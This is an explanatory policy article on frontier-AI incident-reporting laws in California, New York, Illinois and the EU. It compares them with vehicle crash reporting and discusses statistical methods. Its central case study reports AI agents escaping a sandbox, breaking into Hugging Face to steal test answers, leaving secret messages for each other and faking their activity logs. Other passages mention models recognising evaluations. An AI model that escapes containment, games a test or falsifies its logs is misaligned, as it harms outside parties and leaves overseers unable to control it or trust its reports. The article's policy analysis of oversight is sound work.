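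New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois has since enacted SB 315, which uses the same definition of an incident. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), SB 315 sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and takes effect on January 1, 2027, with some duties beginning a year later.

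The EU's Code of Practice gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants. The proposal leaves the reporting duty for general-purpose models in place.

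Federal rules could still override the state laws. KPMG notes that it isn't clear whether anyone will challenge them under Executive Order 14365, which opposes state regulation of AI. A draft bill from two members of Congress would suspend state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) says the bill would affect laws on AI development, which would probably include these reporting duties. The dispute was continuing as of November 29, when Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) described EPIC's campaign against all such federal efforts.

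States could also agree to let a federal reporting rule replace their own. California's emergency office may accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard, even if California then never receives the reports. New York would still require a copy at the same time, according to PolicyRisk.

### What counts as an incident

The state laws cover four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) without permission, and this results in death or injury.
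- A single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage, after a model helps create a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime without human oversight, or evades control.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk."

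Under this definition, the developer of the world's most capable model would not have to report the theft of its weights unless somebody was hurt. The definition also excludes nearly all the harm that chatbot users have described. If a chatbot encouraged one person's suicide, the developer would have to report it only if the case counted as a loss of control. The EU's definition is much broader, because it covers a death to which an AI system contributed "directly or indirectly."

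An incident report under SB 53 can be very short. It must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Every frontier developer has to report, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined for not doing so.

### The breach that California didn't count

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible, built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how the break-in happened during a test of the models' hacking ability. OpenAI had turned off the filters that block dangerous requests and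 confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. The agents exploited an unknown software flaw to get online, then attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

At a legislative hearing on August 10, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the provision on deception could have applied.

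Arnold and Llerena split that provision into three conditions. First, the agents had to have deceived OpenAI, which was debatable because they might only have used every available means of solving the task. Second, the deception had to have happened outside a test designed to provoke it. This was arguably true, since OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and didn't expect them to attack a real company. Third, the breach had to demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe. This condition was the hardest to meet because the breach had caused limited financial harm and no injuries.

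The evidence of deception became stronger after the hearing. In late August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, reported that OpenAI's agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. Faking a log is much more clearly deception than finding a shortcut. However, the condition about catastrophic risk remained open to dispute, so the state may still have read its law correctly.

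The public learned about the breach because the victim detected it and OpenAI chose to explain its part. METR and Redwood could investigate only on OpenAI's terms. They examined 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May, and they agreed not to assess its safeguards or its response. These limits don't undermine their findings from the logs, but the investigation didn't establish how early OpenAI could have stopped the agents.

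Companies have since disclosed other cases in which models from Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorized access to outside systems. Reuters also linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover these incidents either.

According to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026), OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had earlier opposed. In November, the state's attorney general sued OpenAI, blaming the breach on its lack of safeguards (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026).

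### Why zero reports would be weak evidence

California has not published a summary of the incidents reported to it. The first is due from January 1, 2027, and may contain very few incidents or none. The state's page about its reporting portal, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, gives no totals. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee on privacy and consumer protection, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

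A count of zero could mean that nothing dangerous happened, that dangerous events fell below the reporting threshold, that developers didn't notice them, or that developers noticed but didn't report them. If the state's reading is correct, the 2026 count would leave out all the breaches at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

Suppose that so few dangerous events qualify for reporting that the chance of a year without reports is 99% if frontier models are safe and 90% if they are dangerous. After such a year, someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should be only 52% confident that the models are safe. Under a broader law, even safe models would sometimes produce reports. If the chance of a year without reports were then 80% for safe models and 10% for dangerous ones, such a year would raise that person's confidence to 89%.

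If developers detected and reported every qualifying incident, a year with no reports would rule out only rates above three a year, using the rule of three for a 95% confidence bound. If they reported half, it would rule out only rates above six a year. Underreporting hardly matters for a disaster that kills more than 50 people, because the public would probably hear about it anyway, but it matters a great deal for deception, which may leave traces only in the developer's own logs.

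Anonymity could also make the summary hard to use. If the summary covers one or two incidents from a handful of developers, the office may have to remove most of the detail to avoid identifying the company. A useful summary would at least give the number of reports received, the number that qualified, and how many came from developers and how many from the public.

### Why models are harder to cover than cars

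A car crash leaves a damaged vehicle at a specific time and place. A carmaker must report the crash if an airbag deployed while its driving automation system was on, even if no one knows yet whether the system was at fault. By contrast, SB 53's provision on deception requires a developer to judge what its model did and how much risk that revealed before it knows whether it has to report. Arnold and Llerena object that reporting is supposed to produce this information, so the law shouldn't require companies to have it already.

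The developer may also never hear about an incident in a customer's product. Suppose a software company builds a medical assistant on another company's model, and the assistant gives a patient dangerous advice. The patient complains to the clinic, which complains to the software company, but SB 53 doesn't require that company to tell the developer or the state. NHTSA's General Order, by contrast, covers suppliers of driving software as well as carmakers. The EU's Code asks developers to tell their customers and users how to report incidents, but this helps only if those people realize the model was involved.

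Developers see even less of how people use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. SB 53 covers the developers of these models, because its definition of deploying a model includes letting others copy it. But the downloaded copies send no data back, so developers depend on news stories, researchers and users to learn of incidents. A ranking of developers by reported incidents would favor those who release their weights, just as the early crash data favored carmakers without telemetry.

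Nor is there an obvious equivalent of miles driven. One model may answer recipe questions, write software and operate a company's email, with very different risks in each case. This invented example shows how a single overall rate can mislead:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chat conversations | 990 million | 900 million |
| Agent tasks | 10 million | 100 million |
| Unauthorized actions, all by agents | 1,000 | 5,000 |
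| Unauthorized actions per million uses of any kind | 1 | 5 |
| Unauthorized actions per million agent tasks | 100 | 50 |

The agents became twice as safe per task, but the overall rate rose fivefold because people gave them far more work.

The two sets of rules differ most in how severe an incident must be before it must be reported. Damage of just over $1,000 can make a robotaxi crash reportable, whereas SB 53's threshold for property damage is $1 billion. NHTSA expects thousands of crash reports a year, enough to reveal patterns, but regulators can't find patterns in one or two AI incidents, however serious. The maximum fine under the General Order is about $139 million for a related series of violations. Under SB 53 it is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer large enough to be fined.

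SB 53 also covers models that a developer uses internally, whereas NHTSA's rule applies only on public roads. Large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. This matters because companies often have stronger models in-house than the public can use, and may run them with fewer safeguards.

### What researchers and officials want to change

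Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report whatever is most likely to change the government's understanding of the risks. This could include unexpected behavior, advanced capabilities in areas such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security, whether or not anyone is harmed. They would also require a report whenever a developer loses control of a model or someone steals it.

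A broader reporting rule would cover near misses, such as an agent that escapes its sandbox but is caught before it reaches another company. NHTSA rejected near-miss reports for cars because of the burden, and it already has thousands of crashes to study. Regulators of frontier models have almost no qualifying incidents, so near misses may be most of the evidence they can get. The EU's Code mentions data on near misses, but only as part of a report about a serious incident.

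On November 18, the California governor's office published recommendations that would expand incident reporting, require independent testing throughout a model's development and use, and let the state order an emergency shutdown, as described in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, concludes that California must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

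Incident reports should also be more detailed. Arnold and Llerena want regulators to be able to ask how secure the sandbox was, what instructions the agents had, how the company detected the breach and how long it took to stop it. Regulators would need investigative powers, since nobody can list every relevant question in advance. They should then share the answers with people who can act on them, including federal officials and trusted foreign agencies. The EU AI Act permits some such sharing if the parties first agree on confidentiality.

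Often only a company's employees know about an incident it hasn't disclosed. According to GovTech's summary, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which helped shape SB 53, recommended protecting whistleblowers and creating channels for reporting harm after deployment. SB 53's special protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes this narrow eligibility to late amendments.

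An engineer outside the safety team who finds a faked log can still use California's general whistleblower law to report a violation. But if the incident falls below SB 53's threshold, there may be no violation to report. Extending SB 53's whistleblower protection to all staff and contractors would close much of this gap. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

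Users can submit reports through California's portal, though the state must review only those from developers. Letting users attach a conversation or an agent's log would help investigators, who otherwise have only the user's description.

Regulators could ask developers for monthly usage totals, split into broad categories such as chat, programming and agents with access to outside systems. Officials could then tell whether a model had more incidents because it was more dangerous or because people used it more. A dozen numbers a month would reveal little about individual customers. For open-weight models, developers could supply only rough substitutes, such as download counts.

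Incident totals don't show how many incidents went unreported. An auditor could estimate this by drawing a random sample of logs from the riskiest types of use and looking for events that should have been reported. If the auditor found 20 such events and the developer had reported five of them, the reporting probability would be about 25%, with a 95% interval from 9% to 49%. This estimate is rough, but it would be more informative than a count alone.

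Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 has no systematic way to check compliance and leaves the state to rely on media reports, tips and suspicion. California has since passed laws establishing a registry of AI auditors and a framework for independent verification organizations. Illinois goes further by requiring annual audits of large developers from 2028. Those audits cover compliance with the law, so they will improve incident data most if auditors also search for unreported events. The METR and Redwood investigation shows why the company being examined shouldn't set the limits of that search.

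### Costs and objections

An opponent of SB 53 quoted by Kiowa County Press in 2025 said that the bill's "vague disclosure and reporting mandates" would add operational burdens. Writing a date and a short statement takes very little time, so most of the work is deciding whether an incident qualifies. For the Hugging Face breach, that decision involved a legal argument over deception and catastrophic risk. A simpler trigger, such as any unauthorized access to an outside system, would produce more reports but make each decision easier.

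Broader reporting could still overwhelm a small state office and distract engineers during an emergency. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies send a brief notice first and the details once they have contained the incident. Less urgent events could go into periodic reports. Think tanks that favor light regulation also see value in disclosure. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), for example, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

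Privacy is the most serious objection to audits, because logs can contain medical questions, business plans and other people's messages. Auditors could work on the company's premises, read a small sample and take away only totals. That would reduce the intrusion, but strangers would still read private conversations. Audits could start with agents' actions on company systems, which usually involve less personal material and have a high potential for damage.

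Trade secrets and security justify keeping some facts confidential. A detailed account of how an agent escaped could help attackers if the flaw it used hasn't been fixed. But SB 53 exempts every incident report in full from public records requests, with no end date. NHTSA's experience with Tesla shows how much information the public loses when a company can withhold the whole narrative. The state could instead publish a short account of each incident after a delay and withhold only the sensitive parts.

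Companies may also investigate and report less if a report can lead to a lawsuit. Other developers will have noticed that California sued OpenAI after a disclosure that state officials said SB 53 didn't require. Protecting honest reports from penalties would encourage candor, but blanket immunity would let a reckless company escape responsibility by filing a report. A better compromise would be to punish concealment more heavily than the incident itself and leave victims free to sue. Arnold and Llerena point out that if a company must report only what its risk assessments find, it has a reason to do fewer or weaker assessments. The law therefore needs to set minimum standards for them.

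### Finding a warning sign without exposure data

Drug regulators receive reports of side effects without knowing exactly how many people took each drug. One method they use is the proportional reporting ratio, which compares the mix of reports about one product with the mix about all the others:

proportional reporting ratio = (a/(a+b)) / (c/(c+d))

Here is an invented example for AI models:

| | Reports of deleted files | All other reports | Total |
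|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | a = 40 | b = 160 | 200 |
| All other models | c = 60 | d = 1,140 | 1,200 |

Deleted files account for 20% of the reports about Model X but 5% of those about other models, so the ratio is 4. The 95% interval runs from about 2.8 to 5.8, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The ratio would stay the same if twice as many people used Model X and every kind of report doubled, or if Model X's users were half as likely to report problems of every kind. The method therefore works without exposure data.

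The ratio shows only that a type of problem makes up an unusually large share of a model's complaints. If Model X caused every kind of harm ten times as often as its competitors, each ratio would still be 1. The ratio also depends on the number of unrelated complaints. If users sent 600 extra complaints about Model X's flattery, the share about deleted files would fall to 5% and the ratio to 1, even though the model was deleting just as many files. If the developer instead fixed half of the other problems, the ratio would rise to 6.7 and make the improved model look worse.

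Differences in use can also cause a false alarm. A model that people use mainly for programming will get more reports about files than one they use for conversation, so a fair comparison would include only programming use. Publicity about a single case can also cause a false alarm. Investigators should therefore treat a high ratio as a reason to examine the logs, not as a way to rank models.

The method needs many reports, consistent categories and the name of the model in each report, so it would suit a public complaints database far better than California's confidential reports of near-catastrophes. Outsiders could not calculate the ratio from an anonymized summary.

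### Why tests before release can't fill the gap

Testers know how many times they ran a model, so they are not missing exposure data. But a model may recognize that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

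A model that considers that it might be under evaluation doesn't necessarily behave better because of it, but testers can't assume that it makes no difference. Suppose a model behaves well in all of 1,000 tests, which by the rule of three would put its failure rate below 0.3%. If it considered that it might be under evaluation in 960 of them, only the other 40 show how it behaves when it doesn't consider this. Those 40 alone rule out only failure rates above 7.5%.

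More realistic tests would help, but testers also have to guess what people will ask a model to do and which systems they will connect it to. OpenAI's test of hacking skills was supposed to stay inside a sandbox, but the most important result came from what the agents did to a company outside it.
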